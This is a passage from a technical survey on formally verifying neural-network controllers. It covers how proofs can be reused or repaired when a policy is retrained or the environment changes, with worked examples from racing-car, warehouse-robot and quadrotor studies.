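Retraining usually changes all of a network's weights, and therefore its action in almost every state. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, point out that retraining shifts every trajectory a little and leaves no list of what changed, so engineers have to repeat every test that depends on the controller. Proofs about the old policy have to be repeated too. The new policy may well be better, but a verifier has to establish that from the new weights.

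An old proof can sometimes cover a small change to the policy if it leaves enough margin. In the five-step shuttle example, every outward run ends within 0.073 of 1, although the leg only requires 0.1. If a retrained policy's action always differs from the old one by at most 0.013, the difference acts like an extra disturbance, and every run still ends within 0.099 of 1. But proving that this bound holds in every state still requires analysing the new network.

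Verifiers can also reuse parts of an earlier proof. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes several methods for doing this. For example, IVAN starts from the case splits that worked for a related network, and FANC transfers bounds from one network to approximate versions of it. The new network still needs its own proof, but these methods make it faster to produce.

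Another option is to change the policy in only a few places. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses controllers that, like Trainify's, choose one action for each cell of the state space. When verification fails, the method looks for a safer action in the cell where the problem appears. If no action there helps, it tries one step earlier, because a car, for example, may already be going too fast to brake. Since the repair changes the action only in the cells it targets, reachable sets from before the first affected step remain valid, and the verifier resumes from that step. The method repaired unsafe controllers in three benchmarks, including cruise control and docking.

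### Five proofs for every track

Reuse saves the most work when a few policies can combine in many ways. Suppose every racing track consists of segments of five types, in any order. There are 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, different tracks with ten segments, which is too many to verify separately.

With preconditions and postconditions, verification takes five policy proofs, one for each type of segment, and at most 25 hand-over checks, one for each ordered pair of types, since any type can follow any other or itself. Together, the proofs and checks cover tracks of every length, including endless ones. The argument is the same induction as in the cycle theorem, but the order of the segments can remain unknown until the car drives them.

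Adding a sixth type requires one more proof and at most 11 more checks. Retraining one of the five policies requires one new proof, and no new checks if the new policy satisfies the old precondition and postcondition. If both change, up to nine checks need repeating. These counts assume that each proof depends on only one policy, which is not always true in practice.

### A racing car that cannot see its position

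*Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to a simulated F1/10 car, a small self-driving racing car. The five types of segment are straights and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees, all 1.5 metres wide. The car's state is its position, heading and speed, but instead of these values the controller receives 21 distance readings from a LiDAR, a laser sensor with a range of 5 metres. It sets the steering ten times a second. The throttle is constant, which gives a top speed of 2.4 metres per second.

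Ivanov and colleagues also tried to train a single network to drive one whole track, testing sizes of 64, 128 and 256 neurons per layer. None of these networks completed a lap safely, although a larger network or a different reward might have worked. Training by segment was fast and stable, taking about 15 minutes per network, and required only two steering networks, one for each angle of right turn. For left turns, the controller mirrors the sensor readings and reverses the steering, and on straights it uses the 90-degree network.

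The car has no map, so another group of networks, called the mode predictor, predicts the type of segment from the LiDAR readings. Its predictions are sometimes wrong, for example when a sharp turn looks like a straight because the corner is still out of range. The proof for each segment therefore has to cover the whole controller, including any steering network that the predictor might select by mistake.

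An algorithm inferred the preconditions and postconditions from simulated runs. It started with small boxes at the beginning and end of each segment. If a run from a starting box ended outside the final box, the algorithm enlarged the final box to include that end state, then enlarged the starting boxes of the segments that could follow. If a starting box had to include a state from which the car crashed, the attempt failed. The boxes were candidates until a verifier checked them. Ivanov and colleagues repeated the procedure three or four times, with different rewards, before they had a controller they could verify.

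Because any segment can follow any other, all five ended up with the same starting box. The car has to enter each segment at exactly 2.4 metres per second, heading within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead, and between 0.75 and 0.83 metres from the left wall, a range of 8 centimetres on a track 1.5 metres wide. The guarantee covers every track built from these segments, but only if the car starts inside this narrow box.

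### What the proofs cost

Ivanov and colleagues ran the proofs with Verisig, slightly enlarging the boxes to allow for over-approximation. They cut the starting box for each turn into 1,000 pieces and verified each separately. The last column of the table shows an easier version of the problem, in which the controller switches networks exactly when the car enters a new segment.

| Turn | Average hours per piece (1,000 pieces) | Average branches per piece | Average hours per piece with instant switching (20 pieces) |
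|---|---|---|---|
| 90° right | 5.8 | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| 90° left | 7.1 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| 120° right | 12.2 | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| 120° left | 11.4 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

The four turns took about 36,500 hours of computation in total, which would be 19 days on the 80-core machine if each piece ran on one core. Computing with the networks took only about 5% of the time. Much of the difficulty came from the LiDAR, since a small change in position can decide which wall a laser ray hits. The verifier must follow each possibility as a separate branch, and some pieces produced more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours.

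With instant switching, the total would have been about 208 hours. But a real controller reads its sensor only every 0.1 seconds, so the car can travel 0.24 metres into a new segment before the controller reacts. To cover this delay, Ivanov and colleagues extended the starting box by 0.25 metres along the track. They cut the box into 5-millimetre slices, so the extension alone multiplied the number of pieces by 50.

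Left and right turns needed separate proofs because, although the steering is symmetric by design, the mode predictor consists of trained networks that may respond differently to a scene and its reflection. In a second version of the experiment, the controller received the car's exact state and the true type of segment. Symmetry then held, so only the right turns needed proofs. Each proof was split into 24 pieces, and each piece took under five minutes.

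Straights posed a different problem, because they can have any length above a minimum. The obvious box for the car's sideways position and heading is not inductive. A car at its right-hand edge, pointing slightly to the right, leaves the box as soon as it moves and returns only when the network steers it back. Ivanov and colleagues therefore used a smaller, recurrent set and proved two facts:

1. From the starting box, the car reaches the recurrent set before the shortest possible straight ends.
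2. From the recurrent set, the car moves forward and returns to the set after a fixed number of steps. In between, its sideways position, heading and speed stay within the limits of the postcondition.

The second proof, which took only 0.04 hours, applies everywhere on a long straight because the LiDAR readings there do not depend on how far along it the car is. By induction, the car meets the postcondition wherever the straight ends.

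In this controller, the 90-degree network steers in three of the five types of segment, and it can also take over on a sharp turn when the mode predictor mistakes the turn for a straight. Retraining this network for 15 minutes could therefore void all five proofs. Retraining the mode predictor would certainly void them, even if the steering networks stayed the same.

### Reusing policies with statistical guarantees

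Those proofs require equations for the car and its sensor. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, assume only a simulator and a map of connected rooms. They train a policy for each direction in which an agent might leave a room. Along with each policy, the algorithm learns a small finite model of the room, which it uses to calculate how likely the policy is to reach the exit safely. A planner uses these values to choose a route. If the map or the destination changes, the planner can find a new route with the same policies.

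The guarantee limits how far the model's predictions can be from the truth. It depends on the transition loss L, which measures how badly the model predicts the next state, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the states the policy visits. Samples from the simulator give an upper bound on L with a chosen confidence, here 95%. The difference between the predicted and true values is then at most

L / (ξ(1 − γ)),

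where γ is the discount factor and ξ is the fraction of time spent resetting between episodes.

An average of this kind may not hold for a new task. Suppose the model is wrong by 0.5 in a state that makes up 1% of training. That state adds only 0.005 to the average error, but if a new route takes the agent through it every time, the agent faces the full error of 0.5. Delgrange and colleagues reduce this risk by training each room from a wide range of starting states. Their theorem requires that every state the agent keeps visiting in the combined task is also one it keeps visiting in training, which resembles the check that one set lies inside another. The agent may still visit some states more often in the new task than in training, so the theorem multiplies the average loss by an unspecified constant.

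In the experiments, the bound is too loose to be informative. The lowest measured bound on L is 0.32 and γ is 0.99, so it permits a difference of at least 32, although the values lie between 0 and 1.

Delgrange and colleagues trained four policies, one per direction, on a grid of nine rooms, then reused them unchanged on grids with 25 and 49 rooms. The agent reached its goal about half the time with 25 rooms, much as it had with nine, but in under 3% of runs with 49. In an environment based on the video game Doom, the success rate fell from 89% to 39% as the number of opponents rose from 8 to 20. Adding opponents changes the rooms, so this second experiment tests more than reuse under unchanged dynamics.

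The models' predictions were close in Doom, where the predicted value for eight opponents was 0.242 and the measured value was 0.234. But on one version of the nine-room grid, the model predicted 0.434 and the measured value was 0.010.

### Reuse without proof

Several methods from 2026 reuse policies without trying to prove properties that hold in every run. In *LEVER*, Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia (2026) combine policies from a library to solve a new task without further training. To choose an action, their basic method adds up each action's expected rewards under the stored policies. They compare the average return and computing time with those of training a policy from scratch.

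Combining policies works well on small grids when each policy considers only the immediate reward. If a step earns 2 points for gold and 1 point for approaching the exit, it earns 3 in the combined task. The combined policies came close to those trained from scratch, and sometimes beat them, usually in much less time. Results were worse when the policies had learned to plan ahead. Each policy's long-term estimate is based on the agent continuing to follow that policy, but one policy may lead to gold on the left and another to an exit on the right. The method also depends on the library containing the necessary moves. Average return combines gold, progress and hazards in one number, so it does not show how often a policy steps on a hazard.

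In *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications*, Subramanian, Roy and Bansal (2026) generate new policies instead of reusing old ones. Their tasks form a sequence, such as moving the blocks of a tower one by one, with each block at a different height. They train policies for some of the tasks and learn a formula that turns the network weights for one task into those for the next. The formula then produces policies for tasks they did not train on.

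A task counted as solved if the policy satisfied its specification in more than 90% of 1,000 test runs. The share of unseen tasks solved was 6.19 times as high as with GenRL, an earlier method of the same kind. The 90% threshold suits a study of generalisation but is low for a long task, where each further policy lowers the chance of success. Every generated policy also has new weights, so a proof for one task would not apply to the next.

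Li and colleagues come closest to reusing a guarantee. They start with a controller for a simulated humanoid robot and leave its weights unchanged. When the robot falls after a push, they search for a corrective skill and train a rule that decides when to use it. The rule must reject every state recorded in a set of earlier successful runs. Before accepting the skill, they replay those runs and require the robot to repeat each one exactly.

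Even if the old weights stay unchanged, a new rule could activate the new skill in a state that the old controller handled well. The racing car's mode predictor creates a similar dependence between networks. Li and colleagues prove by induction that if the rule never activates the skill during a recorded run, a deterministic simulator will reproduce that run exactly. The proof covers only the recorded runs, so a slightly different push could still cause a new fall.

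The evaluation used 192 pushes kept out of training, across four combinations of robot and motion. The original controllers recovered from 60 pushes, and the updated ones recovered from 122, including all 60. Updating without the protection for recorded runs raised the total to 144. Compared with the protected update, the robot recovered from 33 more pushes but failed on 11 others. Eight of the recorded runs also stopped succeeding without the protection.

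## What is left of a proof when the environment changes?

A change in the environment can invalidate a policy's proof even if the policy stays the same, because the proof depends on both. A crate left in a corridor can break the safety condition of an inductive invariant. Spilling water on part of the floor or installing the controller on a heavier robot can break the step condition.

| Change | What it can break | What still holds |
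|---|---|---|
| New obstacle | The safety condition, because the invariant may now contain unsafe states | The start and step conditions, because the system moves as before |
| Altered dynamics in one region | The step condition at states in that region | The step condition elsewhere, and the start and safety conditions |
| Different system | The step condition at every state | The start and safety conditions, if the new system has the same state variables |

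In the system x' = 0.5x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, the invariant was |x| ≤ 1. A new obstacle between 1.2 and 1.3 lies outside this set, so the proof still holds. An obstacle between 0.7 and 0.8 lies inside it and violates the safety condition. If the system now always starts within 0.65 of zero, the smaller set |x| ≤ 0.65 can be used to prove the same policy safe, because the next state is within 0.425 of zero. The smaller set also works if the dynamics become unknown wherever |x| exceeds 0.7, since no run reaches those states.

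Suppose the new system differs slightly everywhere, so that each next state can be off by up to *d*. The set |x| ≤ 1 remains inductive as long as *d* is at most 0.4. The proof that the state reaches |x| ≤ 0.3 requires *d* to be below 0.05, because its certificate, V = |x|, is only guaranteed to fall by 0.05 per step outside the target.

*Featurized Occupation Measures for Structured Global Search in Numerical Optimal Control* (2026) proves a similar rule for certificates that bound the cost of a control problem. If the dynamics change by at most *d* everywhere, the error in the certificate's inequality grows by at most *d* times the certificate's steepest slope. So if a certificate is guaranteed to fall by only a tiny amount per step, the proof covers only tiny changes in the dynamics. The spacecraft docking certificate of Mandal and colleagues, for example, guaranteed a fall of only 10⁻⁷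 per step.

### Unknown dynamics in a known region

A large change in one place needs a different argument, because the system's new dynamics there may be unknown. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) calculates how much of a probabilistic proof still holds after such a change. The calculation requires knowing where the dynamics changed, but not how.

They start from a reach-avoid supermartingale V, which proves a success probability of at least ρ. Let *m* be the lowest value of V in the changed region. If *m* is at least 1, the same certificate still proves a success probability of

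ρ' = min(ρ, 1 − 1/m).

To see why, check the three conditions again with ρ' in place of ρ:

1. **Start.** Neither V nor the starting states have changed, so V is still at most 1 there.
2. **Unsafe states.** V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) there, and 1/(1 − ρ') is no larger than that.
3. **Fall on average.** Outside the target, V has to fall only where it is below 1/(1 − ρ'). In the changed region it is at least *m*, which is at least 1/(1 − ρ'), so it does not have to fall there. Everywhere else the system moves as before, so V still falls. This is true even if the next state lies in the changed region, because the condition looks only one step ahead.

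The gambler's argument gives the same result, because at most 1/m of runs enter the changed region before reaching the target, and the new bound counts all of them as failures.

The same certificate cannot give a higher bound that holds for every possible change. For instance, the state might stop changing once it enters the region, so V would not decrease there. The third condition would then hold only if 1/(1 − ρ') were at most *m*. Since 1/(1 − ρ') is never below 1, the certificate proves nothing when *m* is below 1. Knowing more about the new dynamics or finding another certificate could still give a better bound.

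The printed theorem takes *m* over the whole changed region, which is too strict if the region overlaps the target. A run is complete once it reaches the target, so a change there cannot affect the result, and those states can be left out of *m*.

The formula also covers new obstacles. V is at least 1/(1 − ρ') throughout the changed region, so the second condition still holds if the whole region becomes unsafe.

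### From 0.88 to 0.70

In the paper's example, a robot moves through a warehouse of nine rooms with slippery floors. One policy takes it from the middle room to the room on its right with a proved probability of at least 0.88, so V is at least 1/0.12 ≈ 8.33 on the walls. Then someone spills water in a room next to the destination, and the bound drops to 0.70. This corresponds to V having a minimum of *m* = 1/0.30 ≈ 3.33 in the wet room.

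The robot does not need to enter the wet room, so its true chance of success may hardly have changed. The bound drops because V is lower in that room than on the walls, and the original task did not require it to be higher. Lutz and colleagues call such certificates loose.

The bound usually drops less when the certificate is steeper. If the dynamics of the one-number system with normally distributed noise become unknown wherever |x| ≥ 1.2, then *m* is 1.44 for V = x², and the bound drops from 0.56 to 0.31. For V = x¹⁰, *m* is about 6.2 and the bound drops only from 0.98 to 0.84.

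When V is a neural network, finding its exact minimum over a region can take a lot of computation. Lutz and colleagues instead cut the region into cells and use interval arithmetic to find a number that V never goes below. Using this number in place of *m* may lower the bound but keeps it valid.

They tested the method on nine policies, changing the dynamics in one of seven rooms each time. For comparison, they ran a standard certification method that treated the changed room as unsafe. The last column gives the average bound for a whole route made of several policies.

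| Method | Average time per policy | Average bound per policy | Average bound per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old certificate | 0.33 s | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Refine the old certificate | 192 s | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Find a new certificate | 919 s | 0.51 | 0.20 |

Keeping the old certificate was about 2,800 times faster than finding a new one and gave a higher bound on average. A new certificate could in principle be at least as good, so the lower average bound from new certificates reflects the limits of the search.

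To choose a route, the method recalculates the bound for every policy and then searches the task graph for the best path. In the warehouse, the original route went through the wet room, so its bound dropped to zero. A detour had a bound of 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.62 ≈ 0.34 and required no changes to any policy or certificate. Detours helped less when the change was next to the final room. Both policies leading into that room had loose certificates, and the average bound was 0.24, compared with 0.40 after refinement.

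For an endless task, any per-lap bound below 1 shrinks to zero as laps accumulate. Worst-case proofs like those of VEL-∞ avoid this, and the rule for when they survive a change is simpler. A proof still holds if the change lies outside every reachable set in it. The shuttle between 0 and 1 never leaves the interval from −0.1 to 1.1, so a change beyond 1.2 leaves the proof for its endless task intact. A change between 0.4 and 0.6 affects both legs, so both need new proofs.

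### Repairing a proof around a new obstacle

When an obstacle blocks the policy's usual path, the policy may have to steer differently, so recalculating a bound is not enough. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) change the policy and certificate only near the obstacle. They assume known dynamics without disturbances and an existing barrier certificate B.

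The method first draws a box, the repair region, around the obstacle. By default, it extends the box by twice the obstacle's width on each side, so an obstacle from 2 to 3 gets a box from 0 to 5. The old policy and B still apply outside the box. Inside it, a new certificate B′ must be at or below zero wherever runs enter the box and positive on the obstacle. The step condition is B(s') ≤ λB(s) outside the box and B′(s') ≤ λ′B′(s) inside it, where λ and λ′ lie between 0 and 1.

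Runs also cross the edge of the box, where the certificate switches. Lv and colleagues use reachability analysis to find the states just before and after each crossing. They then check two conditions, in which α is a positive number that rescales B′:

- **Entry:** the largest value of αB′ just after entering is at most λ times the smallest value of B just before.
- **Exit:** the largest value of B just after leaving is at most λ′ times the smallest value of αB′ just before.

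Under these conditions, no step inside the box, outside it or across its edge can turn a value at or below zero into a positive one, so every run stays safe. The conditions are stricter than safety requires, so the check can reject a safe repair. B′ is already at or below zero wherever runs enter the box, so it would be enough for B to be at or below zero wherever they leave.

The search for B′ has up to three stages:

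1. **Repair the certificate.** The policy stays the same, and so does every layer of an earlier certificate network except the last. The method stretches and shifts the new box to match the region of the earlier certificate, then looks for new last-layer weights. At each point of a grid, the conditions are linear in these weights, so a linear program can find suitable weights or show that none exist. Extra margins, based on Lipschitz constants, cover the states between grid points.
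2. **Change the policy too.** If no weights work, the linear program gives the total amount by which the conditions fail. The method adjusts the policy to reduce this amount and solves the program again. Kresse and colleagues warn that repairing networks by fine-tuning does not guarantee progress or an end to the process, so a time limit is important here.
3. **Retrain locally.** If the second stage runs out of time, the method trains a new policy and certificate for the box alone.

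Lv and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, a pendulum and two small systems called B1 and B2, adding five obstacles to each, one after another. All 20 repairs succeeded. Fifteen needed only the first stage, three needed the second and two needed the third.

| System | First obstacle, repair | First obstacle, full retraining | Later obstacles, repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 s | 1,516 s | 14–15 s |
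| B2 | 50 s | 1,310 s | 11–54 s |
| Mountain Car | 322 s | 1,114 s | 28–29 s |
| Pendulum | 932 s | Failed | 83–86 s |

Full retraining had a two-hour limit per case and succeeded in only three of the 20 cases, the ones shown. Repair was 22, 26 and 3.5 times faster in these cases. The paper's average speed-up of 17.3 is therefore only a rough guide, since it comes from three cases. The 17 failures are stronger evidence for local repair, although they may partly reflect the retraining method. When Lv and colleagues tried two higher learning rates, retraining failed in every case.

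After five obstacles, the repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward on average than the original ones. Some loss is likely in any case, since a detour usually takes longer.

The size of the box affects whether repair succeeds and how extensive it must be. For the third obstacle, repair with the default margin needed only the first stage on all four systems. Shrinking the margin to 60% of the default made repair fail on all four, because a small box leaves too little room to steer. At 140%, two systems needed a new policy and the other two needed local retraining, since the conditions must hold at more states in a larger box.

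Lv and colleagues also compared repair with a shield, which corrects unsafe actions during each run. Repair is done once, while a shield adds computation to every run. In their figures for 200 runs, repair starts to take less total computing time after 33 to 180 runs, depending on the system and number of obstacles. A shield therefore makes more sense for an obstacle that will soon disappear.

The repaired proof covers safety but not progress, so a vehicle that stops in front of the obstacle forever would still meet the proven property. In a repeating task, the verifier must also show that the repaired leg still ends in a state that satisfies the next leg's precondition.

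### Moving a barrier to a different system

Engineers often design a controller for a simple model and then run it on a more complicated machine. Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026) try to transfer the proof as well in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*. They use control barrier functions, which are positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. At every state, some action must keep the function from falling too fast, and in particular from falling below zero.

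The method needs a simulation function, which measures the mismatch between a state of the simple model and a state of the real system. It also needs a rule for steering the simple model so that this mismatch shrinks over time. For each real state, the method finds the closest simple state, takes the simple model's barrier value there, and subtracts a margin that grows with the mismatch. As the mismatch shrinks, the margin must shrink fast enough to make up for the remaining differences between the two systems.

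Bousias and colleagues state a theorem that the result is a valid control barrier function for the real system. This is partly right, since a controller that satisfies the new inequality at every moment keeps the system in the safe set. But the proof assumes that the simple model's inequality holds for every action, while the definition only requires one suitable action to exist, and the real system may be unable to perform that action.

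The problem appears in their own example, where the simple model is a point that can accelerate in any direction and the real system is a quadrotor. Suppose the quadrotor is upright and flying level, straight at the centre of an obstacle. The point could brake at once, but the quadrotor has to tilt first. At the edge of the transferred safe set, no thrust or torque satisfies the inequality. The margin does not help, because the closest simple state has exactly the quadrotor's position and velocity, so both the mismatch and the margin are zero.

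In the one simulated flight that Bousias and colleagues report, the filtered controller avoided every obstacle, although the smoothed trajectory it was tracking ran into some. For a proof, they would also have to show that the quadrotor always has a suitable action. They add that simulation functions are hard to construct for complex systems.

### One barrier for many obstacle layouts

If a barrier depends only on where a vehicle is relative to an obstacle, a controller can apply it to every obstacle on any map. Bhave and Khound (2026) work out when this is valid in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*. The relative coordinates must contain enough information to predict how they will change. If any of it is missing, the barrier's inequality must hold for every value the missing information could take.

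Direction is an example. An aircraft flying up towards an obstacle can brake only by cutting its thrust and letting gravity slow it, while one coming down can brake harder by using its engine. Coordinates that give distance and speed but not direction can be identical in both cases. In tests from below, a barrier trained on such coordinates led to collisions from 16 of 65 starts where braking alone could have prevented them. When the coordinates included direction, there were five collisions.

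Counting variables before training can reveal missing information in the relative coordinates. A quadrotor has 12 state variables and a spherical obstacle has four, for its centre and radius. Moving both together in any of three directions, or rotating them together around a vertical axis, makes no difference, so the relative coordinates need 16 − 4 = 12 independent quantities. A first set of coordinates had only nine, and its barrier met the inequality at 70% of sampled hovering states. A second set, measured from the quadrotor's own orientation, had all 12 and reached 99%.

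Bhave and Khound prove that if the barrier meets its conditions throughout a set of relative coordinates, it meets them for every obstacle on every map. The vehicle then stays safe until it leaves that set, provided the controller always finds a single action that satisfies the inequalities for all nearby obstacles.

The evidence that the trained networks meet these conditions is statistical. For the two simpler vehicles, a verifier proved the main inequality on 99.6% and 97.2% of randomly chosen small boxes. For the quadrotor, the checks covered only individual states. The theorem requires the conditions to hold everywhere in the set, so it does not yet prove any of these vehicles safe.

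In simulation, the quadrotor had no collisions in 576 flights starting from rest, half of them on maps not used during development. These flights relied on an extra safeguard, not covered by the theory, that simulates each action before using it and brakes if necessary. Without the safeguard, five of the 576 flights ended in a collision.

### When full retraining is still needed

Reusing an old certificate fails if the change is too close to the start. V is at most 1 on the starting states, so if the changed region contains any of them, the bound is zero or does not exist. The bound for a whole route is lost in the same way if the change lies across every path to the target. In either case, refining the certificate or modelling the new dynamics may help, but if the old policy fails in the changed region, it needs retraining.

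Local repair needs room around the obstacle. It also assumes that the repair box contains no starting states and that no run can jump directly from one repair box to another. Nearby obstacles can share one larger box, but as obstacles fill more of the space, local retraining becomes almost the same as full retraining.

A large change to the dynamics everywhere, such as a much heavier load or worn brakes, leaves no unchanged region to build on. If the change exceeds the margin in the old proof, a verifier can first check the old policy against the new dynamics. The policy has to change only if that check fails.

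In an endless task, retraining can spread from leg to leg. If the new policy for one leg ends outside the next leg's precondition, that leg's policy needs a new proof and possibly retraining, and so on around the loop. The narrow preconditions in VEL-∞ make this more likely.

Until a new proof is ready, a monitor can check the old certificate while the system runs. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) checks the certificate over a short period ahead, without needing to know the controller's future actions. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, the monitor detected violations with little extra computation. Each check covers only that short period, so the system also needs a safe response to a failed check, such as a backup controller.

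## What does a guarantee cover in a nonlinear system?

A proof applies to a real machine only as far as its assumptions hold there. For the nine-room task, Wang and Zhu's proof for VEL-∞ assumes that the point starts with both coordinates between 0.4 and 0.6, that each step moves it by 0.1 times the action plus a disturbance from W, and that the controller receives the exact position. Under these assumptions, the point is outside the walls at every time step and keeps visiting the rooms forever. The table lists the assumptions behind VEL-∞'s proofs, each with a failure that the proof does not rule out.

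| Assumption | What it means in VEL-∞ | A failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Starting region | The first leg starts inside a stated box | Someone puts the robot down outside the box, and it hits a wall |
| Known dynamics | The equations are known and use polynomial and trigonometric terms | Worn wheels shorten every step, and the robot arrives late |
| Lipschitz continuity | Similar states and actions lead to similar next states | A drone touches the ground and bounces |
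| Bounded disturbance | Every disturbance lies in W | A gust exceeds the bound |
| Full observation | The policy receives the true state | A biased sensor makes the controller switch legs too early |
| Discrete time | Safety holds at each time step | The robot clips a corner between two steps |
| Written specification | The proof covers only what the designer wrote down | A drone sinks below floor level, which no condition forbids |

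Some of these assumptions are stricter than they look. A bouncing ball, for example, can violate Lipschitz continuity. Suppose the ball is falling at 5 metres per second and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. A ball slightly more than half a metre up is still falling at the next step, while one slightly lower has already bounced and is moving up, so two almost identical states lead to opposite velocities. Even the nine-room equations go slightly beyond polynomials and trigonometry, because they clip each action to the range from −1 to 1. The clipping makes no difference if the verifier shows that every action already lies in that range.

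The specification can also leave out things a person would take for granted. Two of Wang and Zhu's eight specifications, for Mountain Car and for the quadrotor that flies between three positions, contain no safety condition. None of the benchmarks includes a battery. If battery charge were a state variable, each lap would use some of it, so no cycle could return to its starting region without a leg for recharging.

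### What a single violation does

The proof does not cover disturbances outside W, but the effect of such a disturbance depends on when it happens. In the five-step shuttle from earlier, W limits each disturbance to 0.02, and the outward leg has to end within 0.1 of 1. If a gust of 0.2, ten times the limit, hits at the first step, every run still ends within 0.085 of 1 because later steps shrink the gust's effect. A gust of only 0.05 at the last step can leave the state 0.103 from 1, just outside the required region.

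Such a miss could be serious in VEL-∞ because a leg's linear rules end at step H. If a run has not arrived by then, the controller has no verified action to take next.

Sensor errors affect both the controller's actions and when it switches. If the next leg's proof covers starting positions between 0.927 and 1.011 and the sensor reads 0.02 too high, the controller can switch at a true position of 0.91, where the proof does not apply. Small sensor errors also make proofs much harder to find, as in the cruise-control experiments of Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker.

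### Between the time steps

The point in the nine-room task can move 0.1 along each axis per step, or about 0.14 diagonally, so it could cross a thin wall without being inside it at any time step. A safety margin prevents this if the point moves in straight lines. Every place on a straight path is within half the path's length of one end, so the point cannot cross a wall between steps if its distance from every wall at each step is more than 0.071 plus half the largest disturbance.

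*Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) instead proves safety at every moment. In its example, a car must reach a goal without driving past it. The controller chooses an acceleration, and an opponent then chooses how long the car keeps it, between half and all of the maximum control cycle. The proof gives an upper limit on speed at each position so that the car can still stop, and a lower limit so that it keeps making progress.

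The length of the cycle matters because the car may have to wait before it can brake. At 10 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If it first accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for 0.1 seconds, it needs 11.4 metres. A controller that checked only whether the car could stop in time by braking now would allow that acceleration 11 metres from the goal, and the car would overshoot. The proofs for the racing car dealt with a similar delay by extending the starting boxes.

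### Why nonlinear proofs are local

In a linear system without disturbances, doubling the starting state doubles every later state, so a system that converges from a small region around the equilibrium converges from everywhere. Nonlinear systems do not scale this way. In the system x' = 0.5x + 0.5x³, where x' is the next state, the cubic term is negligible near zero and the state roughly halves at each step. From 0.9 the state still moves towards zero, but from 1.1 it moves to about 1.22 and keeps growing. A proof of convergence to zero can therefore cover only states between -1 and 1.

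The verifier can also limit a guarantee to a bounded region. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* explains that solvers can analyse unbounded regions for polynomial systems, but that the general problem is undecidable when the equations contain functions such as sine or tanh. Its solver therefore checks a bounded box.

Approximation errors also grow faster than the sets themselves. When a verifier replaces a curved function with a straight line, the error grows with the square of the set's width. Suppose a computed set of half-width *r* therefore has half-width 0.9r + 0.5r² at the next step. If the half-width starts at 0.1, it shrinks to 0.095 and keeps shrinking. If it starts at 0.3, it grows to 0.315 and then without limit, even if the true set is shrinking. This is one reason tools can sometimes prove a property only from a smaller starting set, as happened with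 the cart-pole and spacecraft problems in ARCH-COMP.

More state variables make the problem worse because splitting the set takes exponentially more pieces and a certificate of a fixed shape covers a smaller fraction of the region. The disc in the earlier Lyapunov example filled 79% of its square, but the corresponding ball fills only 8% of a six-dimensional cube and 0.03% of a twelve-dimensional one.

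Another approach, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, treats the disturbance as an opponent and computes the states from which the controller can succeed whatever the disturbance does. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) that the traditional version solves an equation on a grid, so computation again grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers now train neural networks to approximate the solution. This scales better, but the result is not a proof unless someone verifies the network.

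Wang and Zhu's experiments are a modest test of nonlinear systems. Their largest system has six state variables, and only four of the eight specifications are for environments they describe as nonlinear. They acknowledge that reachability analysis may not scale to complex dynamics.

### Learning the equations from data

VEL-∞ needs the equations in advance. Wang and Zhu's earlier system for safe exploration, VELM (2024), doesn't have this requirement. VELM collects transitions from the real environment and searches for a formula, built from arithmetic, sines and cosines, that predicts the next state. One of the rules it found for the cart-pole is that position increases by 0.02 times velocity at each step. VELM then sets an error bound ε equal to the largest prediction error in the data, and the verifier allows for every error up to ε.

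The guarantee depends on the probability that the real next state falls outside this range. If that probability is at most δ for every state and action, a run stays safe for *t* steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. For δ = 0.0001, this bound is 98% after 200 steps and 37% after 10,000. For an endless task it is zero, as with the per-cycle bounds earlier.

The paper does not calculate δ. If the formula had been fixed beforehand and all transitions came from the same distribution, the next error would exceed the largest of 10,000 earlier ones with a probability of about 0.0001. But VELM fits the formula to the same data, and the theorem needs the limit to hold at every state, including rarely visited ones. To keep the risk below 1% over 200 steps, δ would have to be below about 0.00005. (The condition printed in the paper is much looser and does not ensure this.)

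The first policy has no model to rely on and may behave unsafely. Later policies had almost no safety violations in ten tasks, and VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, an earlier method that also learns a model. If the verifier is sound, the remaining violations under the shield must come from errors in the model.

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) aims for certainty instead of a probability. The designer lists terms that may appear in the equations, such as sin(angle), and the method finds their coefficients from recorded states, actions and rates of change. Without noise, the data determine the coefficients exactly if there are at least as many samples as terms and the samples are varied enough. If the data are noisy, many sets of coefficients fit them, and the Lyapunov function must decrease for every such set.

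This requires a bound on the total noise in the data. For the pendulum, each measured rate of change could be off by 0.01, and the method succeeded with both 50 and 1,000 samples. More samples made the proof harder, because the assumed total noise grows with the square root of their number. The bound must cover the worst case, in which all the errors point in the same direction and don't average out.

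The noise bound covers only the recorded data, so the proof does not cover a gust that occurs while the controller is running. The proof also does not cover terms missing from the list, such as dry friction.

The proof also has a gap near the equilibrium, where it needs an upper bound on the curvature of the equations. The method uses the largest curvature found at sampled points, but the curvature could be higher between them. It also samples only inside a small ball and then applies the bound to a larger one. Interval arithmetic over the larger ball could fix both problems. For the iron ball held up by a magnet, the check would fail if the true maximum curvature were more than about 54% above the sampled value.

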